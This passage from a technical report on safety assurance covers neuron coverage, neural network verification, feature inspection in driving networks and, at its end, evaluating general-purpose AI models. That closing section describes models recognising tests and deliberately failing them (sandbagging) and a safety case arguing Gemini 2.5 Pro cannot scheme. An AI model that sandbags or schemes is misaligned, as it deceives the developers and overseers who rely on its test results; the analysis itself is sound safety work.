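MC/DC is much harder to apply to a large network, where nobody has labelled a neuron "stripes" and the number of pairs is vast. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the computation required grows roughly with the square of both the number of tests and the size of the network, and leaves the criterion out of its own evaluation. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) provide a tool that measures a form of MC/DC alongside the simpler criteria. They tried the metrics on small image classifiers and on TaxiNet, a network used in autonomous aircraft taxiing.

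Surprise adequacy records the activations that a test image produces and measures how much they differ from those of the training images, either as a distance or as an estimated likelihood. Surprise coverage then divides the range of possible values into intervals and counts how many the tests reach. A simple version uses the distance to the nearest training image. Suppose the detector's training data contain the first two scenes in the coverage table and a daytime zebra crossing. A new image of a person on a zebra crossing at night has a distance of zero, and one of a person on bare asphalt at night has a distance of 0.3 because the stripes neuron is off. This would be a good reason to label the second image and test the detector on it. But the network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly, and a smear on the lens can also cause unusual activations in a real network.

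### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li and colleagues questioned early reports that high coverage exposes faults. Those reports relied on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. In a preliminary study, they found such examples throughout the finely divided space that the coverage criteria define, where natural images were very sparse. They concluded that the search for adversarial changes, rather than higher coverage, had probably found the faults.

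Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the link between coverage and test quality more directly. They raised coverage deliberately by modifying existing attack algorithms to reward changes that activate more neurons. Higher coverage led to test suites that found fewer defects, contained less natural-looking images, and produced predictions spread less evenly across classes.

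Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, also compared coverage-guided generation of adversarial examples with gradient-based methods, which change the pixels in the directions that most affect the network's output. The coverage-guided method was less effective. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* and confirmed this. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the limited correlation stated in its title.

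Kim and colleagues examined NeuraL Coverage, a newer criterion that Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adds up how much neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together, rather than counting neurons above a threshold. The value can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that does not raise the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the value varied by up to 10.4 per cent. The network's last layer also contributed more than 89 per cent of the total, so the value hardly reflected the other layers.

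They also checked an assumption behind the original evaluation of this criterion, that slightly perturbed images are a weaker test set than the original images if the perturbations leave the predictions unchanged. They made 101 deliberately faulty versions of a network, of which the original images exposed 44 and the perturbed images 46. This result casts doubt on the assumption that the perturbed set must be weaker, though a difference of two does not show that it is better.

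Most of these studies count adversarial examples as the faults to find. Kim and colleagues point out that researchers have hardly evaluated coverage against other kinds, such as ordinary images that a network gets wrong. The negative results are therefore weaker evidence about shortcuts like the zebra stripes than about adversarial attacks. Still, a manufacturer that cites neuron coverage in a safety case is responsible for showing that it finds such shortcuts. Kim and colleagues mention one measure that correlates strongly with fault detection, Input Distribution Coverage. It uses a separate network to reduce each image to a few numbers and counts combinations of them, so it measures the variety of the test images, not the activity of the network under test.

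There are good reasons to expect neuron coverage to be less informative than code coverage. A programmer writes a line of code for a purpose, and in aviation engineers can trace it to a requirement. If no test executes the line, its behaviour is untested. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) notes that a learned component's behaviour comes mainly from data. Every image passes through every neuron, and "activated" only means that the neuron's output exceeded a threshold the tester chose. If a neuron's output never exceeds that threshold, the tester has no requirement to consult to find out what kind of scene is missing.

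A neuron's effect also depends on which other neurons are active. A network of 300 neurons that are each either on or off has up to $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$, activation patterns, though many cannot occur. Full neuron coverage requires only that each neuron be on in at least one test.

### Proving a property for every input in a range

Formal verification can deal with many of these patterns together. The property that researchers prove most often is local robustness. For a detector with score $f$ and a known image $x$ of a pedestrian, it takes the form

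$$\forall x' :\quad \max_i |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x')\ge 0.6$$

This condition means that the detector still reports a pedestrian however the pixels change, as long as no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. For a network that chooses among several classes, the correct class must keep the highest score. Even if $\varepsilon$ is one brightness level out of 255, a small photograph has far too many altered versions to test one by one.

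Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to prove such a property. The verifier replaces each input with a range and calculates the range of each neuron in turn. Take a network with two inputs, both 0.5 in the original image, two neurons and an output $y$ that must stay at 0.6 or above:

| Quantity | Range for ε = 0.05 | Range for ε = 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
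| $h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)$ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| $h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$ | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 |
| $y=h_1-h_2$ | 0.8 to 1.1 | 0.4 to 1.3 |

For the smaller change, $y$ is at least 0.8, which proves the property. For the larger change, the lower bound is 0.4, which neither proves nor disproves it. This bound combines the smallest value of $h_1$ with the largest value of $h_2$, which cannot occur together because the first requires both inputs to be 0.35 and the second requires $x_1$ to be 0.65.

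A better verifier splits the problem into two cases. If $x_1\le x_2$, then $h_2$ is zero and $y=x_1+x_2$, which is at least 0.7. If $x_1>x_2$, then $y=(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)=2x_2$, which is also at least 0.7. The property therefore holds for the larger change too. But each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so verifiers are designed to split as few neurons as possible.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

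Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of 13 verifiers on standard hardware. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds of this general kind with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Its results on five sets of problems show how much the outcome depends on the network and the property:

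| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, image classification | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| MetaRoom, objects under camera movement | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
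| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Fifteen of the VGG16 proofs took less than 30 seconds and the other three took about 18 minutes each. The ACAS Xu problems once took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Whether a proof succeeds depends on more than the network's size. No verifier proved any robustness property for the traffic sign networks, although they are about a hundredth the size of VGG16 and two of them classify more than 95 per cent of German test signs correctly. The proportions are not estimates of how robust networks are in general. The Tiny ImageNet problems, for example, exclude images that a basic method could already verify.

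Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this lowers its accuracy. One such network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, classifies 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly. The winning verifier could prove that 66.0 per cent stay correct when every pixel may change by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, a similar network classifies 57.2 per cent correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 35.5 per cent.

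The verifiers can be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, the runner-up, gave none, though its developers had an AI coding tool write it over two months. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems on small vision transformers, each in about a second. The next best tool reported 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, but the benchmark mostly excludes images for which one is easy to find, and its proposers warn that it may not expose faulty verifiers. An assessor should want an independent check before relying on those 200 proofs. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually output proofs that others can check.

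Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds numbers. An input very close to the limit can therefore fall on either side of it, depending on the software that runs the network.

### The specification problem

A verifier needs a precise description of the inputs and of the correct output. The five inputs of ACAS Xu describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can write a rule such as "if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, do not advise that there is no conflict". A proof of this rule applies to the whole region of possible encounters it covers.

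Nobody can write "the image contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels. People appear in countless poses, clothes and lighting conditions, and are often partly hidden. If engineers had a formula that recognised them all, they could use it instead of the network. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe a "semantic gap" between what designers intend and what they specify. They attribute it partly to environments that nobody can describe completely, and note that current certification requires a complete and correct specification before a system operates.

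Local robustness avoids the difficulty by starting from an image a person has already labelled. If the altered image looks almost the same, the label should still apply. But this limits the proof to small changes around known images. With $\varepsilon$ at 2/255, the proof cannot cover replacing a zebra crossing with bare asphalt, which would change many pixels by far more. A verifier could prove the zebra-crossing detector robust on every night image in its test set without revealing that the detector depends on the stripes. It could even prove that the detector's failure to find somebody on bare asphalt is robust, since small changes may not raise the score from 0.4 to 0.6.

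Some of the competition's problems are meant to represent more meaningful changes. MetaRoom covers the movement of a camera in a room, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Other problems put an image generator in front of the network. In one set, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The network then estimates the distance from the image. The verifier has only five inputs to consider, and checks whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. The winner proved this in eight cases out of 21 and refuted it in 12. In a similar set based on aircraft taxiing, several verifiers settled all 60 problems, proving 59.

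These proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce. If the generator was trained on the same night recordings as the pedestrian detector, it might seldom or never produce a person on bare asphalt, and a proof about its images would leave out the same people as the original tests. As with a simulator, the manufacturer would need evidence that the generator represents real streets.

### Claims that each method can support

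The two methods could support different claims in the safety case for a car with a learned pedestrian detector and a learned braking controller:

| Claim | Possible evidence | What else the claim needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests exercise every condition in the hand-written code | MC/DC | Tests written from the requirements |
| The test images produce varied activations in the detector | Neuron or surprise coverage | Nothing more, but the claim itself says little about safety |
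| Camera noise up to a stated size does not change the detector's output on 10,000 labelled images | Local robustness proofs | Evidence that real noise stays within that size |
| The controller brakes for every gap and speed in a stated range | A proof over the whole range | Evidence that the measured gap and speed are accurate |
| The detector finds people throughout the town | Neither method is enough | Evidence about the streets and about what the detector relies on |

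Neuron coverage is weak evidence for the last claim because a reliable detector and one that relies on stripes could both reach 100 per cent. By the measure that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, evidence that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false gives the claim no support. Coverage is more useful during development, when testers can use surprising images to decide where to collect more data.

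A proof about the controller is much stronger, since it rules out failure for every combination of gap and speed in the range and fits the deductive argument that Bloomfield and Rushby want. But the controller gets its measurements from perception. If the detector misses a person on bare asphalt, the controller receives no gap to that person, and the proof that it would brake at 20 metres does not protect them.

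## Inspecting learned features in vision and driving networks

A tester can measure a network's coverage, or prove that it tolerates camera noise, without knowing what any neuron responds to. But to inspect the pedestrian detector that has partly learned zebra crossings, an assessor has to find out whether its activations contain information about the stripes, and whether it uses this information when it reports a pedestrian. Most inspection methods address only one of these questions.

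### How inspectors get from activations to features

An attribution map marks the pixels of a single image that affected the output. A simple kind multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by the change in the score $f$ that a small change in the pixel would cause:

$$m_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For a night scene on a zebra crossing, a heat map might highlight the area around the pedestrian's feet. That area also includes the stripes, so the map doesn't show whether the detector responds to the feet or the stripes. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, also warn that heat maps are poor at showing features such as lighting or weather, which have no specific location in the image.

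A probe is a small classifier that the inspector trains on the network's activations. To test for stripes, for example, the inspector runs images with and without stripes through the network, records the activations $a$ at one layer, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w\cdot a+b$ is positive when there are stripes. The network does not change. The inspector then measures the probe's accuracy on new images. If half of them contain stripes, 50 per cent accuracy is no better than guessing.

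The same weights, scaled to length one, give a concept activation vector $v$, a direction in which activations move when stripes appear. The inspector can then calculate how the rest of the network, $h$, responds to a small step in that direction:

$$S(x)=\nabla h(a(x))\cdot v$$

The usual summary is the share of images for which $S(x)$ is positive. This share measures the effect on the score, not on the decision. In the simplified detector, which adds a stripes score to a body score, $S$ is positive in every image, but by day the body score alone is enough for the detector to report a pedestrian.

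Probes and concept vectors require the inspector to name a concept first. An inspector can look for features that nobody has named by collecting the images that activate each neuron most and checking what they have in common. Some inspectors also generate an artificial image, called a feature visualisation, that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because networks can represent more features than they have neurons.

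Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate these features. An autoencoder learns a dictionary $D$ of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

$$a\approx Dz,\qquad\text{with most entries of } z \text{ equal to zero}$$

Inspectors then label the entries of $z$ the same way they label neurons. Motzkus and Bernhard applied the technique to GTRS, a network that scores candidate paths for a car. Their dictionary had 256 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. They found several features for a car ahead, some more sensitive than others to its distance, type and colour. They also found one for yellow road markings at left turns. They consider it generally infeasible to give every feature a clear meaning.

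An intervention changes an activation and reruns the rest of the network. Inspectors can set feature $i$ to zero or to its average value $\bar z_i$, or swap in its value from another image. The measured effect on the output is then

$$\Delta_i=f(z)-f\big(z^{(i\leftarrow \bar z_i)}\big)$$

Interventions give the most direct evidence that a network uses a feature, but a large enough change can produce activations that no real image would cause.

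### Information that a network has but does not use

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) show how much information a network can contain without using it. They examined six small models that answer questions about images, including one trained on driving scenes. They used a simulator to make sets of images that differed in a single respect, such as whether a pedestrian was on the road or which of a truck's indicators was flashing. They trained probes on 400 images per answer at each distance and tested them on 50 from a town that was not in the training images.

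The model InternVL3.5 did little better than chance at identifying which of a truck's indicators was on from five metres away, but a probe on its last layer was nearly always right. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a "cognitive failure". In a "perceptual failure", the probe fails too. Both produce the same wrong answer, but a better image encoder would help only with a perceptual failure.

They then added the probe's direction to a model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model described a scene. Moving one model's activations towards "no person" removed the pedestrian from its description of a rural road and left most of the rest intact, so the direction does affect the output. The probes for a pedestrian's presence were also 82 to 98 per cent accurate on real photographs, but those photographs showed people about five metres away. In the simulated images, accuracy was nearly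 perfect up to 20 metres and then declined, and none of these images showed pedestrians at night. A company that wanted to know whether its network represents people on dark roads would have to repeat the work with images of those conditions.

A failed probe is also weak evidence that information is absent. To save storage, Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole image, and the probes could barely detect which way a pedestrian was facing. When they averaged the left and right halves separately, probes on some models' image encoders did better at short range, so the network had contained some information that the first probes had missed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise urge care about what researchers conclude from the presence of information in a network, in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

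### A probe and an intervention on the zebra-crossing detector

The numbers in this example are invented. An inspector takes 1,000 night images of people on zebra crossings and makes a copy of each with the stripes painted out. A probe trained on some of the pairs distinguishes originals from copies in the remaining pairs with 97 per cent accuracy. A second probe detects lit shop signs with 95 per cent accuracy. At this point the inspector has no more reason to worry about stripes than about shop signs.

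The inspector then intervenes along the stripes direction $v$. In each crossing image, the part of the activations that lies along $v$ takes the value it has in the twin without stripes:

$$a'=a+\big(v\cdot a_{\text{twin}}-v\cdot a\big)\,v$$

For comparison, the inspector removes the shop signs in the same way and also makes a change of equal size in a random direction. In another 1,000 images, which show people at night away from crossings, the inspector adds the stripes instead of removing them.

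| Change to the activations | People found on crossings | People found elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 990 | 500 |
| Stripes removed | 520 | not applicable |
| Stripes added | not applicable | 965 |
| Shop signs removed | 988 | 498 |
| Random direction | 985 | 495 |

Removing the stripes makes the detector lose 470 of the 1,000 people on crossings, nearly as many as it loses when people cross elsewhere. Removing the shop signs or the random direction makes almost no difference, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the losses. In the safety case, this result is a rebutting defeater for the claim that the detector finds people equally well wherever they cross.

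The company retrains the detector with more varied night scenes, and the inspector repeats the test with a new probe. Removing the stripes now costs only 3 people in 1,000, which gives an upper limit of about 0.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The safety case could include the following:

- Claim: at night on the town's zebra crossings, fewer than 1 per cent of detections depend on the stripes.
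- Evidence: the intervention on 1,000 images, with the two comparisons.
- Side claim: the images are a fair sample of the town's crossings at night.
- Side claim: the direction $v$ carries all the information about stripes that the detector uses.

The last side claim is the hardest to support. The inspector can check it by running the detector on the twins. If the detector misses 40 more people when the stripes are painted out but only 3 more under the intervention, either information about the stripes is reaching the output by another route or the painting has disturbed something else. For this claim, the painted images are arguably better evidence than the intervention, and testing with them is purely behavioural. Feature inspection can still help, because the inspector may first come to suspect the stripes while labelling features, and can use the features to find where in the network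 the problem lies.

A claim of this kind can be true of an unsafe detector. For example, a detector could ignore stripes and still miss half of all pedestrians.

### Drivers that learn from the wrong cause

Shortcuts can also come from the driver's own actions. A driving network trained by imitation learns to predict what a human driver did in each recorded situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a camera view that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking well from the light, but on the road the light comes on only after the network itself has braked, so a network that relies on it does not stop for a pedestrian. If the dashboard is masked during training, the network has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

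They call this causal misidentification, and its symptom is that more information makes driving worse. Their clearest evidence from driving is an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the realistic streets of a video game. Two networks had the same architecture, but only one received the car's recent path:

| | With history | Without history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
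| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with history predicted the human driver better but had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision figures vary a lot between runs, but de Haan and colleagues saw the same pattern in simpler tasks. When they displayed the previous action on the Pong screen, the imitator made smaller errors on held-out demonstrations but scored worse when it played.

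To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can run with any subset of its inputs masked. They either try different masks in the environment or ask the expert what to do in situations where the masked versions disagree, then keep the mask that works best. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ masks, so instead of trying them all, they fit a simple model of how much each input helps.

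Later work found more specific versions of this problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with policies that learn to repeat their previous action. In the inertia problem, a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to discourage an imitator from relying on irrelevant parts of the scene. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each version has so far needed either its own fix or the burdensome remedy of asking an expert during training, and the problem remains a "standing hazard".

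These cases are evidence against relying on recorded data, but not against behavioural testing in general. Letting Wang's two networks drive would have shown which one was worse. Inspecting their learned features would be more useful for explaining why it was worse, or for spotting its dependence on history before it drives.

### What inspectors have found in driving networks

Since at least 2017, researchers have made maps of what steering networks respond to. That year, Bojarski and colleagues published a study of a network that steers a car from camera images. Their maps highlighted lane markings, the edges of the road and other cars. To check the maps, they shifted the highlighted pixels sideways. This changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image did, while shifting only the background changed it much less. These results support the maps far better than a few plausible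 pictures would.

The newer studies look for features inside the network. Motzkus and Bernhard found a shortcut in GTRS. The network has separate outputs for properties of a path such as progress, collisions and obeying traffic lights, so they could measure which features influence which output. One of the "car ahead" features affects the traffic-light output. A car is often close in front at a junction or red light, and GTRS appears to have learned this correlation.

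GTRS scored 0.9987 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights on the benchmark, so the shortcut barely lowered its score there. The shortcut might matter when the car is first in line at a red light, which a tester could check by removing the car ahead from recorded scenes. Until someone runs that test, the finding shows that the network uses a questionable cue, but not that it runs red lights because of that cue.

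They also set three features to zero, one because it had a negative influence on several outputs and two because they were closely correlated with it. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, but part of that gain only reversed a drop caused by the autoencoder, since GTRS had scored 0.524 before they inserted it. The progress score fell from 0.64 to 0.54, so the modified network was also more cautious. They had selected the features by their effect on the outputs, so an intervention can improve a network even if nobody knows what the features represent.

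In a simpler check on a second network, iPad, removing the image from the rear camera did not change the features at all. This finding would defeat a safety case claim that relied on that camera to detect traffic approaching from behind.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained sparse autoencoders on a planner that uses one camera. Groups of features indicated whether the car's route went straight, left or right with 98.3 per cent accuracy, but this is less impressive because the planner receives the route as an input. Their breakdown of what makes the features vary is more informative. The image alone accounted for 14 per cent of the variation, its combinations with other inputs for 18.5 per cent, and the route and the car's recent motion for the rest.

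They then tested whether the features that respond to a hazard also control braking. They edited photographs to turn green lights red or to add stop signs and pedestrians, and noted which features changed. Separately, they amplified each of those features and measured the change in braking. The feature and the braking changed in the same direction in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about half expected from guessing, and the correlation was only 0.17. Some features both respond to a red light and cause braking, but a feature's response to a red light is a poor guide to its effect on braking. The planner did not control a car during these tests, so the effect on a whole drive is unknown.

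Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, compared seven kinds of dictionary on three networks that predict how a scene will develop and choose a path. They looked for the single unit that best marked the position of cars, large vehicles, roads or traffic lights in an image. They scored units by F1, which is 1 if a unit marks exactly the right area and near 0 if it marks hardly any of it. The seven methods averaged between 0.17 and 0.35. The method with the highest average scored 0.67 on roads but averaged only about 0.24 on the other three categories. A road is large and usually in the same place, so it is probably the easiest of the four to find and the least useful for avoiding a collision.

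Tao and colleagues also prevented two simulated collisions with trucks by changing the activations of units they had linked to cars and roads. They chose both scenes and searched for changes that worked. In one scene, the change was ten times as large as the original activations. This shows that someone can control the car through these units, but not that the network normally uses them to drive.

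Some driving networks write out their reasons, but this text cannot replace inspection if it has little effect on the planned path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured that effect in four such networks. They edited the text, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how much more the planned path moved than when the text was only reworded. Even in the most sensitive model, the largest effect was 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras. In two models, deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler changed the path more than reversing its meaning did.

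Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction each model stated with the path it planned. AutoVLA followed its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, no better than a coin toss. The comparison may slightly understate Alpamayo's consistency, because they judged direction by where the path ended. A small nudge to the left on a road that bends right could therefore count as a contradiction. Still, a written explanation is another output of the network, and an assessor needs evidence that it matches what the network does.

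### Tests of the inspection methods themselves

An attribution map can look right without reflecting how the network makes its decision. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats a warning that edge detectors produce coherent pictures unrelated to a network's decision. A map that mostly traces the outlines in a photograph would highlight a pedestrian regardless of what the pedestrian detector had learned.

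In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed two simple checks of whether a saliency map reflects what a network has learned. In the first, they replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and make the map again. This removes what the network learned, so a map that hardly changes cannot be showing it. In the second, they train a network on images with shuffled labels and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

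Some saliency methods do better than others when a network's layers are randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, for integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell close to zero once the last layer was randomised. By contrast, *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows that maps from layer-wise relevance propagation still contained the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomised. Motzkus and Bernhard's heat maps come from a method built on layer-wise relevance propagation, so their interventions deserve more weight than their heat maps.

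*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes these checks because it finds that their results depend on the images. It instead places two objects in each image and trains a network to classify only one of them, so that the correct map is known in advance. Vanilla and guided backpropagation both pass this version. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the original checks to object detectors, which are closer to what a car uses. Passing these checks is weak evidence that a map is accurate, since a map can depend on the trained weights and still mislead.

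For safety, it matters more whether inspectors can find a shortcut they do not already suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted artefacts in training images so that networks demonstrably relied on them, then tried attribution maps, concept methods and a method that ranks training images by influence. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know what the artefact was, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes highlighted an artefact that the network did not use.

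Feature visualisations have a similar weakness. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks whose visualisations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks handled natural images. They also found that ordinary networks process feature visualisations very differently from natural images. The first result requires tampering with the network, which an assessor might rule out, but the second does not.

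In a comparison by Gagvani and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder helped only slightly more than simpler tools. They trained a small add-on that used the autoencoder's features to improve the planner's choice of path, and it reduced the error by 3.44 per cent. With the raw activations instead, the add-on achieved 80 per cent of that improvement, or about 2.8 per cent. Replacing the trained autoencoder with an encoder that started from random weights and learned along with the add-on gave 2.86 per cent. For language models, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that probes on autoencoder features did not consistently beat simpler probes.

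An accurate dictionary isn't necessarily meaningful either. Tao and colleagues found that one type of autoencoder reproduced the activations less accurately than another but matched the labelled road scenes better. Barez and colleagues list further problems, including duplicate features and features that change when the autoencoder starts from different random numbers. If a "stripes" feature appears in one run but not the next, an assessor should hesitate to base a claim on it.

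Most of these comparisons rank one method against another. In *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, a thesis built around a pedestrian detector, Gauerhof objects that such benchmarks do not suit a safety argument, because the best method might still not be good enough. The assessor needs to know how often a method misses a harmful feature.

### What it means to find nothing

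If an inspector finds that the detector relies on stripes and confirms this with an intervention, the safety case must address that fault, however much of the network remains unexplained. The completeness problem is that finding no harmful feature supports safety only if the search would probably have found any that existed.

A search can miss a feature in several ways. Probes test only for concepts that somebody thought to name. A dictionary can miss features because it reproduces the activations incompletely. In the study by Tao and colleagues, the most accurate method captured about 75 per cent of the variation in the activations. The remaining quarter may be noise, or it may include a small feature that matters on a dark road. Inspectors also can't interpret everything in the dictionary.

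Testing features one at a time can also miss redundant ones. Suppose two features both respond to stripes, and the detector uses whichever is stronger. Removing either one changes nothing, so an inspector who tests them separately will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that their "car ahead" features are partly redundant in this way. Testing every pair in a dictionary of 256 features takes 32,640 interventions, and testing every group of three takes about 2.8 million, each run on many images.

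A company can test how well inspectors find learned shortcuts by planting some. It could train 20 detectors with known shortcuts, mix them with sound ones, and give them all to inspectors who don't know which is which. If the inspectors found all 20 shortcuts, the company could be 95 per cent confident that they find at least 86 per cent of similar shortcuts. That figure may not apply to shortcuts that arise by accident, because people plant the ones they can imagine, and training may produce others that are harder to recognise. The inspectors' false alarms matter too, because a team that flagged every detector would also find all 20.

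Scenario testing has much the same limitation as probing. Even if a suite covers every listed combination of parameters, testers learn little from it about a parameter missing from the list, just as researchers learn little from a set of probes about a concept that nobody named. Testers can also plant faults to measure how well their methods find them, but they may overestimate those methods if they plant only faults that are easy to find.

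Testers can draw scenes at random from real traffic. If the system passes all $n$ of them, the test puts an upper bound of about $3/n$ on its failure rate. This bound covers even faults that nobody has thought of, because every fault contributes to the failure rate in proportion to how often it causes harm. Inspectors have no comparable way to draw features at random, because a network does not come with a list of its features or of how often each one matters on the road. Finding 10,000 harmless features therefore would not limit the harm that the next one could do.

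A random sample of traffic may contain very few people crossing bare asphalt at night. But an inspector who finds the stripes feature while examining ordinary night scenes can predict that the detector will do badly in places where it has never been tested. A tester can then confirm the prediction with a few hundred images.

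## General-purpose AI models: claims about what a model cannot or will not do

A pedestrian detector has one task, so a tester who samples enough real street scenes can put an upper limit on how often it fails. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can write software, answer medical questions, or work for hours as an agent that runs programs by itself. Its developer may have to argue that it lacks a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks, or a dangerous disposition, such as deceiving the people it works for, and neither claim is about how often it fails at a known task.

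### When failing a test counts as good news

A general-purpose model has no operational design domain to sample from. Its developer can randomly sample conversations from last month's use, but the $3/n$ bound then applies only to conversations like those, not to ones that involve tools customers connect later or one determined person's attempt at misuse.

Developers support a claim that a model cannot do something by showing that it fails relevant tasks. For example, they take failure on a set of hacking exercises as a sign that the model cannot hack. But the model may have failed because the instructions were unclear or because it lacked a tool that a real attacker would provide. Researchers call getting a model to perform as well as it can "elicitation". If elicitation is poor, the results give only a lower bound on the model's ability.

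A model may also recognise a test, perhaps because the task mentions a fictional company or contains an implausibly convenient password. It might then behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task (sandbagging). The pedestrian detector may also perform differently on simulated images, but not in order to influence the tester.

An example with invented numbers shows how much deliberate failure could weaken test evidence. Suppose a model without the dangerous ability would fail the tests with probability 0.95, and a model that had the ability and tried its best would fail with probability 0.10. By the measure that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, a failure scores 0.85/1.05, or 0.81, as evidence of inability. If half of the capable models would recognise the tests and fail on purpose, a capable model's probability of failure rises to 0.55, and the score drops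 to 0.40/1.50, or 0.27. More tests of the same kind would add little evidence, because a model that recognises one would probably recognise the others.

### Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model, when used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the case from outside the company.

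DeepMind did not try to show that the model's aims were good. It argued that the model would be harmless even if they were bad:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. It also needs at least basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
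- It therefore could not cause severe harm by scheming.

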